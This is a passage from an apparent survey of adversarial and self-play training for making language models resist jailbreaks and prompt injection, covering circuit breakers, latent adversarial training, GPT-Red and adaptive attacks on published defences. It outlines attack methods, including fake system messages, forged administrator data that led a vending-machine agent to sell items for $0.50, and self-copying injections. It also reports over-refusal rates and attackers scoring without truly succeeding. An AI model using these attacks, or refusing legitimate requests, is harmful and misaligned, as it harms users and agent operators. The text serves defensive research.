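After the embeddings, a prompt passes through a stack of layers, each of which calculates new lists of numbers, called activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, disturbed these instead. They divided the network at one layer into a first part f and a second part g, and trained it on the objective

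min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the length of δ at most ε

This objective differs from the usual min-max objective only in where the program adds δ. Later layers represent a text more abstractly than the embeddings do, so attacks with very different wording may produce similar activations. A single disturbance there could therefore stand in for many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues don't assume that a real attacker can reach the activations. Some disturbances produce activations that no text could, but the researchers argue that this extra freedom helps make up for the attacks developers fail to find.

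In their first experiments with language, they compared disturbing a hidden layer with disturbing the embeddings on Redwood Research's injury-detection task. Disturbing the hidden layer gave a better balance between accuracy on ordinary text and accuracy on attacks written by people, but only by about 1%. In some experiments, both kinds of training made a language model respond more readily to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in it.

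Casper and colleagues let the disturbance push the model away from the right answer in any direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues used it to push the model toward a particular harmful reply, as CAT does. They disturbed four layers spaced through the network at once, along with the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% of requests to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Ordinary refusal training had already reduced GCG's rate to 3.9% but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. With latent adversarial training, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

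On an older Llama model, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. It reduced GPU time only about 36-fold, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many of them a GPU can run in parallel. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

More recent work has tried to reduce how much harmful data such training requires. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, train on 66 statements from personality research, none of which mention harm. They hypothesise that stable personality traits and harm avoidance share some internal structure. The training takes minutes on one GPU.

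### Circuit breakers

CAT and latent adversarial training search for a disturbance, then train the model to give the right *output* despite it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, left out the search and trained the activations themselves. The model reads two sets of text. The first contains harmful replies, and the second contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. A frozen copy of the model reads the same texts, and training minimises

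L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h(x₁), h₀(x₁))) + c₂ · ‖h(x₂) − h₀(x₂)‖

where x₁ is a harmful text, x₂ a harmless one, h the activations of the model in training, and h₀ those of the frozen copy. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It starts at 1, because the two models are identical. Training turns the activations on harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones, while the second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. The weight c₁ shrinks during training and c₂ grows.

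If an attack later gets the model to begin a harmful reply, the model no longer has the activations it needs to continue, and the text usually becomes incoherent. In principle, the wording of the attack doesn't matter, so the developer needs to cover only the kinds of harmful output, which are far fewer than the prompts that could elicit them.

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, the original model complied with 76.7% of requests, an R2D2 model with 31.7%, and the circuit-breaker model with 9.8%. The R2D2 model did slightly better than the circuit-breaker model against GCG, the attack used in R2D2's training. Circuit breakers barely lowered the score on a test of conversation, from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10, while the R2D2 model scored 6.00.

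These were impressive results for 2024, although attackers who adapted their search to the method later got past it. Zou and colleagues also found that when they trained on one category of harm and tested on another, protection depended largely on how similar the two were. They designed the method for single exchanges and for content that a model should never produce. That excludes much of prompt injection, where sending an email may be right if the user asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page.

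### Natural prompts that training missed

Models trained with these methods often withstood an elaborate GCG suffix but complied when the request was translated or put in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) say this happens because adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss around each prompt averaged over the training prompts, while developers care about that loss averaged over all the prompts people might naturally write. A better search for disturbances improves protection around each training prompt, but it doesn't help with a natural prompt that is far from all of them.

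Giving some existing examples more weight can't fill that gap either. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) concentrates training on the examples that are hardest for the model, which uses a dataset more efficiently but adds no new kinds of prompt.

Hu and colleagues get new prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can readily produce a reply to a prompt but not a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model starts with all the tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. As *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) explains, it can therefore hold a reply fixed and fill in the prompt. Given an omelette recipe, it might produce a plain request for the recipe, a cookery student's exam question, or a message from someone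 with six eggs to use up. Each run gives a different prompt that might plausibly precede the reply.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), does this for 100 harmful replies. The diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts for each reply, and the researchers keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect. They then run CAT on these 1,600 prompts, disturbing their embeddings. The training loss also penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. The generated prompts are meant to cover the range of natural language, while the disturbances are meant to cover the embeddings close to each prompt.

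The main test used 100 harmful requests, and a request counted as lost if any of an attack's prompts succeeded. Best-of-N makes 1,000 versions of a request by randomly scrambling the letters inside words, changing capitals and altering individual characters. The diffusion attack tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both text attacks and disturbed embeddings. The last column shows the score on XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A higher score is better.

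| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion attack | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT without disturbances | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
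| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The diffusion attack succeeded on at least 77% of requests against every earlier defence, although those defences had looked strong against GCG and PAIR. DAT reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 36%, and to 18% on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the disturbances, the model withstood most diffusion attacks, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88% of requests.

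Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts by the same method used to generate DAT's training data. Against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, DAT did about as well as CAT. The experiment shows that a model can learn to resist a broad family of attacks from 1,600 examples, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to attacks that a diffusion model would rarely produce. Hu and colleagues cite translation and the past tense as the failures they want to fix, but tested neither.

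DAT also causes over-refusal, as the older methods do, and lowers the model's XSTest score by 20 percentage points. The circuit breakers model seems to avoid this problem, but its training data included XSTest.

Further experiments suggest that the quality of the prompts matters as much as their number. The diffusion attack succeeded on 54% of requests when the researchers trained on one generated prompt per harmful reply, and on 22% when they trained on 16. When they instead used the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, it succeeded on 61%, more often than with the single prompt.

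Hu and colleagues also prove that the average loss on generated prompts can differ from the average on natural ones by at most

2 · M · d

where M is the largest possible loss and d measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If d were 0.05, the two averages would differ by at most a tenth of M. But nobody can measure d for natural language. The theorem also concerns an average, and a model with a low average loss may still fail on rare prompts, which an attacker is free to look for.

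*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the missing test, which used translated requests and scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5 7B, replies scored 15.8 with no defence, 6.4 after latent adversarial training and 6.0 after DAT, so the generated prompts added little to the older method's reduction. All the existing methods did badly when the attack disguised requests as programming tasks, and DAT reduced the score only from the original model's 23.3 to 19.4.

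Chen and colleagues argue that the disturbances used in CAT, targeted latent training and DAT are too narrow. All three methods push the model towards one fixed harmful reply, so the model practises resisting only one kind of failure at a time. Their alternative has no target reply. It adds many different disturbances at an early layer, measures how each one shifts the activations at a later layer, and searches for disturbances that maximise the nuclear norm of these shifts. The nuclear norm grows when the shifts are large and when they point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

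Some of the resulting disturbances made the model answer in another language, take on a role or write in code, although nobody had specified these behaviours. Training the model to refuse under all of them reduced the score on disguised programming tasks to 6.3. The 64 most dissimilar disturbances worked as well as the full set of 512, so variety mattered more than quantity. Training also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless borderline questions from 5.6% to 12.5%, compared with 15.4% for DAT. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding disturbances to the activations, however varied, explores only states near those the model already reaches.

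## Training attacker and defender against each other

An attacker model whose weights never change keeps returning to the same strategies, even though it can write any text. A defender can learn to resist those strategies without becoming robust to others. In self-play, reinforcement learning trains the attacker and defender at the same time. Once the defender resists a strategy, the attacker stops getting reward for it and has to find another, which gives the defender something new to learn from.

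Programs have reached a superhuman level at chess and Go in much the same way, by playing against themselves. The rules of those games determine which moves are legal and who has won. For attacks on language models, the developer has to define the permitted moves and supply a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, and the result depends on how good both are.

### One round of the game

According to Wallace and colleagues, each round of GPT-Red's training starts with a program selecting a conversation, a set of files and one of several defenders. In the conversation, for example, a user might ask an email assistant to move a dentist's appointment. The program also chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of an email from the dentist's office, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to send out a simulated password.

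The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It submits a final version when it has no more revisions to make or runs out of time, and the program discards the earlier trials. The attack gets no reward if automatic checks find that it broke a rule, for example by changing something other than the email's body.

If the attack is valid, the program inserts it into the email, and the defender continues from the point where it opens the message. The attacker earns a reward if the password is leaked, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and moves the appointment. The program then updates both models and draws the next scenario.

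These rewards do not make a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. If the assistant leaks nothing but also forgets the appointment, neither side earns anything.

Smaller projects often train the two sides in turns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* freezes the defender for a fixed number of steps while the attacker learns, then does the reverse. The defender's training data include harmless requests that it has to answer helpfully, so it can't win by refusing everything.

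### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both attacker and defender in a jailbreaking game. The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it. It aims to make harmful requests harder to recognise and harmless ones look suspicious, without changing whether the request is actually harmful. The defender then answers the rewritten request. The model reasons before each move, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

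The WildGuard classifier then predicts whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The defender's reward has two parts, one for giving a harmless response and one for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If each part is worth 1 or −1, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful request, −2 for giving a harmful response to one, and 1 − 1 = 0 for refusing a harmless request. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a little extra for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

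The attacker and defender share one set of weights but receive opposite rewards, so the training program normalises the advantages separately for each role. It also trains the model on ordinary questions and answers. Without these questions and answers, the game made one model even harder to jailbreak but lowered its win rate on a general helpfulness test from 36.9% to 21.0%.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion weights, each taking about two to four hours on four GPUs. Against Qwen2.5 14B, static jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded on 37.2% of prompts after training, down from 74.2%, and PAIR succeeded on 10.8% of requests, down from 21.8%. The model still answered 96.9% of harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, down from 99.2%, and its helpfulness did not suffer. Training helped least against X-Teaming, in which language models plan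 an attack over several messages. X-Teaming succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

The same study also tested latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances inside the network. On Llama 3.1 8B, this removed nearly all harmful responses, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 92.4% before training. The model trained with self-play instead answered 94.8%.

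### What the equilibrium guarantee needs

Liu and colleagues motivate the game with a theorem. Let a be the attacker's prompt, d the defender's response, and r(a, d) the judge's score, which is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a bare refusal, and up to 1 for a response that is both safe and helpful. The attacker wants the average score to be low and the defender wants it to be high:

min over π_A max over π_D of E [ r(a, d) ]

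The two players' strategies, π_A and π_D, form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score at −1, the lowest possible, so the average at equilibrium must already be −1. But the defender could raise it to 0 or more by refusing everything, so the two are not at equilibrium.

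A defender like this would cover the whole space of attacks. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Two learners can also cycle through strategies without settling, like rock-paper-scissors players who always switch to whatever would have beaten the last move. The models in the experiments were not at equilibrium, since PAIR still succeeded against the best of those tested on more than a tenth of requests.

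The theorem also relies on the judge, because a response counts as "safe" if the judge scores it as safe. If the judge misses some kind of harm, a defender can cause that harm and still be at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the quirks of WildGuard by training a model with a different classifier and grading it with WildGuard, and by using other judges for the adaptive attacks. The improvements remained. This is good evidence against simple reward hacking, but most of these judges are language models and may miss the same harms.

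The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. In practice, the attacker rewrites a given request in a single message, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from the original model's way of writing. It would almost never produce a GCG suffix, and it cannot hold a multi-turn conversation like X-Teaming's. When Liu and colleagues restate the theorem for a game with constraints, it guarantees safety only against attackers that obey those constraints.

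Even if all these conditions held, the proof would guarantee only that a language model's average score on each prompt is at least 0. This is because the proof assumes the defender has one fixed response to each prompt, whereas a language model samples its responses. On a prompt the attacker never uses, a defender could help safely nine times out of ten, scoring 1 each time, and cause harm the tenth time, scoring −1. Its average would be 0.8, which satisfies the guarantee.

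The theorem doesn't require the defender to be useful, either. If the attacker sends only requests that deserve a refusal, a defender that refuses everything can be at equilibrium. The training data includes harmless requests to prevent this.

### Separate models and different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against a zero-sum game because it makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker whose reward is the reverse of the defender's can win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They also object to using one model for both roles, because a model that readily writes harmful attacks is unlikely to be a safe defender.

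The AdvGame method trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. When the request is harmful, the attacker wins if the defender complies. When it is harmless, the attacker wins if the defender avoids the question as though it were harmful. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and it gets no reward for producing gibberish.

The judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Language models do this more reliably than they score single responses. The update resembles DPO, but both responses come from a recent version of the defender, so the training data include the defender's current mistakes.

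Paulus and colleagues tested their own defender and one released by Liu and colleagues, both trained from Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded. The last column gives the results for AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten attempts per request.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
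| One model in both roles | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Separate models (AdvGame) | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame was much more robust to attacks in readable language. It did no better against the gibberish strings that GCG produces, because its own attacker stays close to ordinary text and never generates anything like them. Paulus and colleagues leave such strings to filters that detect improbable text.

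The figures for the shared model are also worse than those its creators reported. Liu and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 18.5% against their own 7B model, half the rate in the table. PAIR also succeeded more often against the original model in the table's test than in theirs, so part of the difference comes from how each group ran and judged the attack.

AdvGame made another model, Llama 3.1 8B, more robust but less likely to answer harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks. It answered 69.9% of them after training, compared with 98.8% before.

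### Learning in turns: CHASE

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran a loop small enough for a single GPU. An attacker with 14 billion weights learns to jailbreak Llama 3.1 8B, the defender trains on the successful attacks, and the cycle repeats. The attacker receives no examples of jailbreaks and no description of known strategies. Its reward is

R = (how well the attack got past the defender) × (how fully the response met the original request)

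Multiplying the two prevents a common form of cheating, in which the attacker gets an answer by making the request harmless.

The defender had the same trouble with sparse rewards that attackers have. At first it complied with every successful attack, so nearly all its responses earned zero reward and provided little signal for GRPO training. Even so, GRPO raised its refusal rate on these attacks to 48%. The researchers then sampled many responses from this partly trained model, kept the best refusals, and used them for supervised fine-tuning together with ordinary questions and answers.

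They tested the defender on five kinds of attack that were not in its training data, and scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for convincing, specific harmful help. The average score fell by 43.2% after one cycle, from 0.479 to 0.272, and by 76.0% after three. The first cycle was ordinary adversarial training, because the attacker had not yet faced an improved defender, so only the later cycles tested the effect of training the two against each other.

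A control experiment suggests that the source of the attacks mattered. When the researchers repeated the first cycle with attacks from PAIR alone, the average fell by 28.6%. The resulting model resisted PAIR very well but was hardly more robust to persuasion-based attacks. The CHASE defender was instead weak against PAIR, where its scores fell by only 20–28% in the first cycle. On one of two sets of translated requests, its score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

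The model also answered only 44.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, and only 8% of those set in games or stories. Its score on a conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. These problems appeared after just one cycle.

The later cycles show that a success rate can be misleading without a measure of harm. Between the first and third cycles, the share of the attacker's prompts that avoided a refusal rose from 51% to 76%, but the responses became so vague that their average harmfulness fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

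### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model, in July 2026. It started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, whereas the largest models in the experiments above have 14 billion weights. Training it took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety training run. They mixed in some of the company's ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would keep following instructions and reporting honestly.

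A run of that size needs an enormous number of scenarios. OpenAI made them from its large existing collection of agent training tasks by interrupting an agent as it read outside text and letting the attacker edit that text. The attack might be in a web page, an email, a calendar entry, the output of a developer's tool or a file in a coding project. OpenAI can do the same with any new kind of task it adds to its ordinary training.

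In some scenarios, the attacker gets an image generator and has to submit a picture, such as a banner advertisement on a page the agent is viewing. If the picture replaces a document, it must preserve the facts the agent needs for the user's task. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a false web address on it.

For direct injections, OpenAI expanded the IH-Challenge tasks, which a program grades. For jailbreaks, a grader measures how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible. The training program rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, since the user learns nothing new from the reply. It also rejects jailbreaks that don't look like plausible conversations. This second filter keeps the training realistic but also excludes the strange inputs that gradient search finds.

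To test a draft attack, GPT-Red saves it in a file and calls a tool that runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, verdicts from judges, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red can also write programs that try many versions of an attack at once. In one case it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and testing which group contained the PIN.

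The tool matters because it lets the attacker learn from the result of each draft before trying the next. In an experiment with a frozen attacker on IH-Challenge tasks, this sequential approach broke the defender in more scenarios than using the same number of queries on independent attempts. Its advantage grew with the number of queries.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, to keep it from settling on one strategy. Wallace and colleagues tested this idea by training an early version against nine frozen models. When they tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, many failed, because the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to the model it was attacking.

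### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Training the attacker and defender together is more complicated than training the defender against a frozen attacker, but it produced better defenders in three separate comparisons.

Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model on IH-Challenge tasks against three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model with a tool for querying the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender's resistance to direct injections it had not seen in training rose fastest and ended highest when it trained against the self-play attacker. The frozen attacker with the tool is a strong baseline because the original IH-Challenge training used a similar one.

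Liu and colleagues found that static jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B on 50.5% of WildJailbreak prompts after the model was trained on fixed attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The difference was smaller on other tests, and one test showed no difference. When Paulus and colleagues froze the attacker in AdvGame, the attack success rate on a similar test rose from 8.5% to 16.6%.

But changing either of two other design choices weakened AdvGame's defender more than stopping the attacker from learning did. When the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them, the rate rose to 30.8%. AdvGame normally generates its training data with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. When it used the latest weights instead, the rate was 49.5%.

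Self-play also improves the attacker. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another through self-play, then sorted their attacks into 35 known tactics. The first attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30%. At OpenAI, attackers trained alone were good at beating the defender they had trained against but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on a single strategy.

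OpenAI's experiments also offer some evidence that the attacker and defender don't just cycle through the same strategies. Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models throughout a run and matched each attacker against each defender. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, early or late, so they had not forgotten old strategies while learning new ones. The order in which strategies appeared also suggests progress. The attacker began with crude attempts to override the system message and only later started imitating the defender's chain of thought.

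### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a set of unfamiliar scenarios recreated from a public contest in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

Part of that difference comes from GPT-Red's ability to query the defender before submitting an attack. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the contestants when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it had the same tool as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. The contest gave people little chance to do this because its scenarios fixed the goal and the place for the attack.

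GPT-Red has also attacked a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders through Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by faking data that made its message appear to come from an administrator.

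### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI built GPT-Red to improve its production models. According to OpenAI's announcement, once GPT-Red had finished training, it generated prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker whose weights no longer changed, and was not one of the defenders in the self-play. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped train OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

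The table gives the main results. Resistance is the share of attacks that fail.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that imitate the model's chain of thought | An attacker trained to specialise in them | 95.9% resistance, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Direct injections in held-out scenarios | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeed |
| Indirect injections in the contest scenarios | GPT-Red, querying GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
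| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | Above 50% and up to 89% resistance |
| Indirect injections from the contest | People, writing against earlier models | 100% resistance |

These are large improvements. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often, whereas several of the smaller loops made models more robust by making them refuse too much.

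The figure of under 4% is not directly comparable with the earlier 84%, although GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both cases. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one successful attack against GPT-5.1, while the lower figure is an average over single attempts.

The held-out tests are the best evidence about coverage. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 stopped more than half of the attacks in every test, so what it learned generalized beyond the attacks it was trained on. But it never stopped more than 89% of them, and in the hardest test it may have failed nearly half the time. Some of those failures are grading errors, which make a score of 100% impossible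 on some of the tests.

GPT-Red or a closely related attacker wrote the attacks in most of these tests, including five of the six benchmarks for direct injection. A weakness that GPT-Red never targets would be missing from both the training and the tests. Even for the kinds of attack GPT-Red does generate, the average failure rate can be misleading. GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but on 4.1% of those from the attacker that specialised in imitating its chain of thought.

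The test with the contest scenarios is adaptive, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, and Wen and colleagues' attackers often failed against models other than the one they had trained against. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test and might do much better than 4%.

The perfect score on human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because those attacks are static and were written for other models.

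It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 had already learned the instruction hierarchy, but GPT-5.6 is newer and more capable in many other ways, and more capable models tend to be harder to attack. The controlled experiment on the smaller GPT-5 model is better evidence that self-play improves robustness, though it can't show how large the effect was on GPT-5.6.

The strongest results are for prompt injection in text. GPT-Red was trained less on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues plan to extend its training in all three areas and describe robustness as "far from solved".

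### Goals that someone has to add

Self-play searches for new ways to reach a goal, but developers still choose the goals. On 25 September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that prompt injections could copy themselves from one agent to another like a computer worm. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the company discovered them in June during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. In addition to the attacker's usual goals, it had required the injection to make the model repeat it somewhere others would read it.

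In the simplest case, an email contained a hidden instruction to quote the whole message in any reply. The assistant obeyed, so its reply carried the same instruction to the next reader. In a more complex case, GPT-5.5 followed a series of Slack messages that led it away from the user's task, then forwarded the injection to other people.

OpenAI has now made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training goals, so future models will face such attacks before release. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the company had seen no effects outside simulated tool calls. Outside commentators recommended that businesses also limit which of their agents can write to files or send messages, which would slow the spread of an injection even if a model obeyed it.

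## Whether resistance carries over to new kinds of attack

In GPT-5.6's hardest held-out tests, the attacks still came from GPT-Red, the same model that had written its training attacks. An outsider's attacks may differ much more from those used in training. For example, a developer might train an email assistant on injections that make the user's task look already finished. An attacker could then search harder for a better version of that trick, switch to another kind of attack, such as imitating a system message, or write in another language or an encoding. The attacker might also have access that the developer's threat model ruled out, for example to the assistant's training data. In experiments, resistance does not weaken steadily from the first of these changes to the last.

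### Twelve defences attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Three relied on the wording of prompts, three on training the model, four on filters, and two on information hidden from the attacker. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

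Every attack followed the same loop, which was to propose some texts, score them, keep the best and use those to write more. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient search changed individual tokens. They used it against only one defence, a prompting method.
- An attacker model learned by reinforcement learning. It had sessions of five attempts, and the best attempt in each session counted.
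- An evolutionary search had a language model rewrite promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare yes or no would have given the search nothing to build on.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they did not try to limit the resources the attacks used. They also picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence, so the results don't rank the defences.

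The three trained defences did no better than the rest. Chen and colleagues had reported that static attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign about 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded against it in 96% of scenarios. The table compares Meta-SecAlign with its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and with GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence.

| Model | Static attack | Search, up to 800 queries per scenario | Median queries to first success |
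|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training more than doubled the attacker's work but prevented very few of the attacks. Against circuit breakers, the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. Against StruQ, it had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task, and it succeeded in every case tested, usually by writing text that looked like a system message. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because the attacker had sometimes earned high scores without succeeding.

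StruQ's training attacks were appended instructions and fake answers, so a fake system message belongs to a different family. Because the experiment combined a stronger search with a new family, it can't show which of the two defeated the model. However, when Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks from the evolutionary search, they noticed no strategy that was new to the literature.

People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them could try a scenario that the search attempted only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nine months later, GPT-Red far outperformed people on a different set of scenarios, so people may no longer be better at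 attacks of this kind.

### Whether the search must be part of training

Nasr and colleagues infer that a fixed set of attacks is not enough and that developers have to search for attacks inside the training loop, which protects only against the kinds of attack they search for.

The three trained defences are good evidence that training on fixed sets of examples tends to fail. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign learned from premade attacks, and circuit breakers learned from harmful texts without any search for attacks. But the evidence that searching for attacks during training works came from image classifiers. None of the 12 defences trained the main language model against a strong attacker that adapted during training.

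Data Sentinel came closest, but it failed. It is a detector that asks a language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows, and it flags the text as an injection if the model doesn't repeat the word. Its developers trained it with a min-max objective to make it more sensitive to adaptive attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker still got past it and diverted the main model from one classification task to another, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about as high as with no defence. The injected text redefined the terms of the model's task, which is much harder to detect than telling the model to drop it. Searching for attacks during training is little help against attacks that the search would never produce.

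Self-play has since provided some of the missing evidence for language models. Defenders became more robust when the attacker kept learning, and GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of GPT-Red's held-out attacks. These results suggest that resistance can carry over to attacks not seen in training. But because GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both training and testing, the results don't show whether resistance carries over to attacks from other sources.

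Training an attacker and defender in a loop is not enough by itself, however. In the final rounds of Tava's experiment with such a loop, 57–65% of the attacker's latest attacks succeeded, even though 83–88% of them shared one opening and the defender had trained repeatedly on this narrow set of attacks. The defender had appeared to learn its training data perfectly, favouring the better response more strongly than the original model did in all of the last 20 training pairs of each update. Longer training might have closed the gap, since each update took only about 12 steps, and the experiment was run only once.

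There is also evidence that a fixed set of attacks can sometimes be enough. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five open reasoning models on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was clean, and the other was the same request with an injection added or a jailbreak disguise around it. Training minimised

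L = Σ ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of a frozen copy. The sum covers every layer, but only the last few tokens, typically about six. These tokens mark the start of the model's reply and are the same in both prompts. The model learns to begin its reply in the same internal state whether or not the request is disguised, so if the frozen copy refuses the plain request, the trained model should refuse the disguised one.

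The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each finished model. These attackers beat the undefended models nearly every time. In the jailbreak tests, they almost never succeeded against three of the five trained models, although each model had learned from only about 100 pairs.

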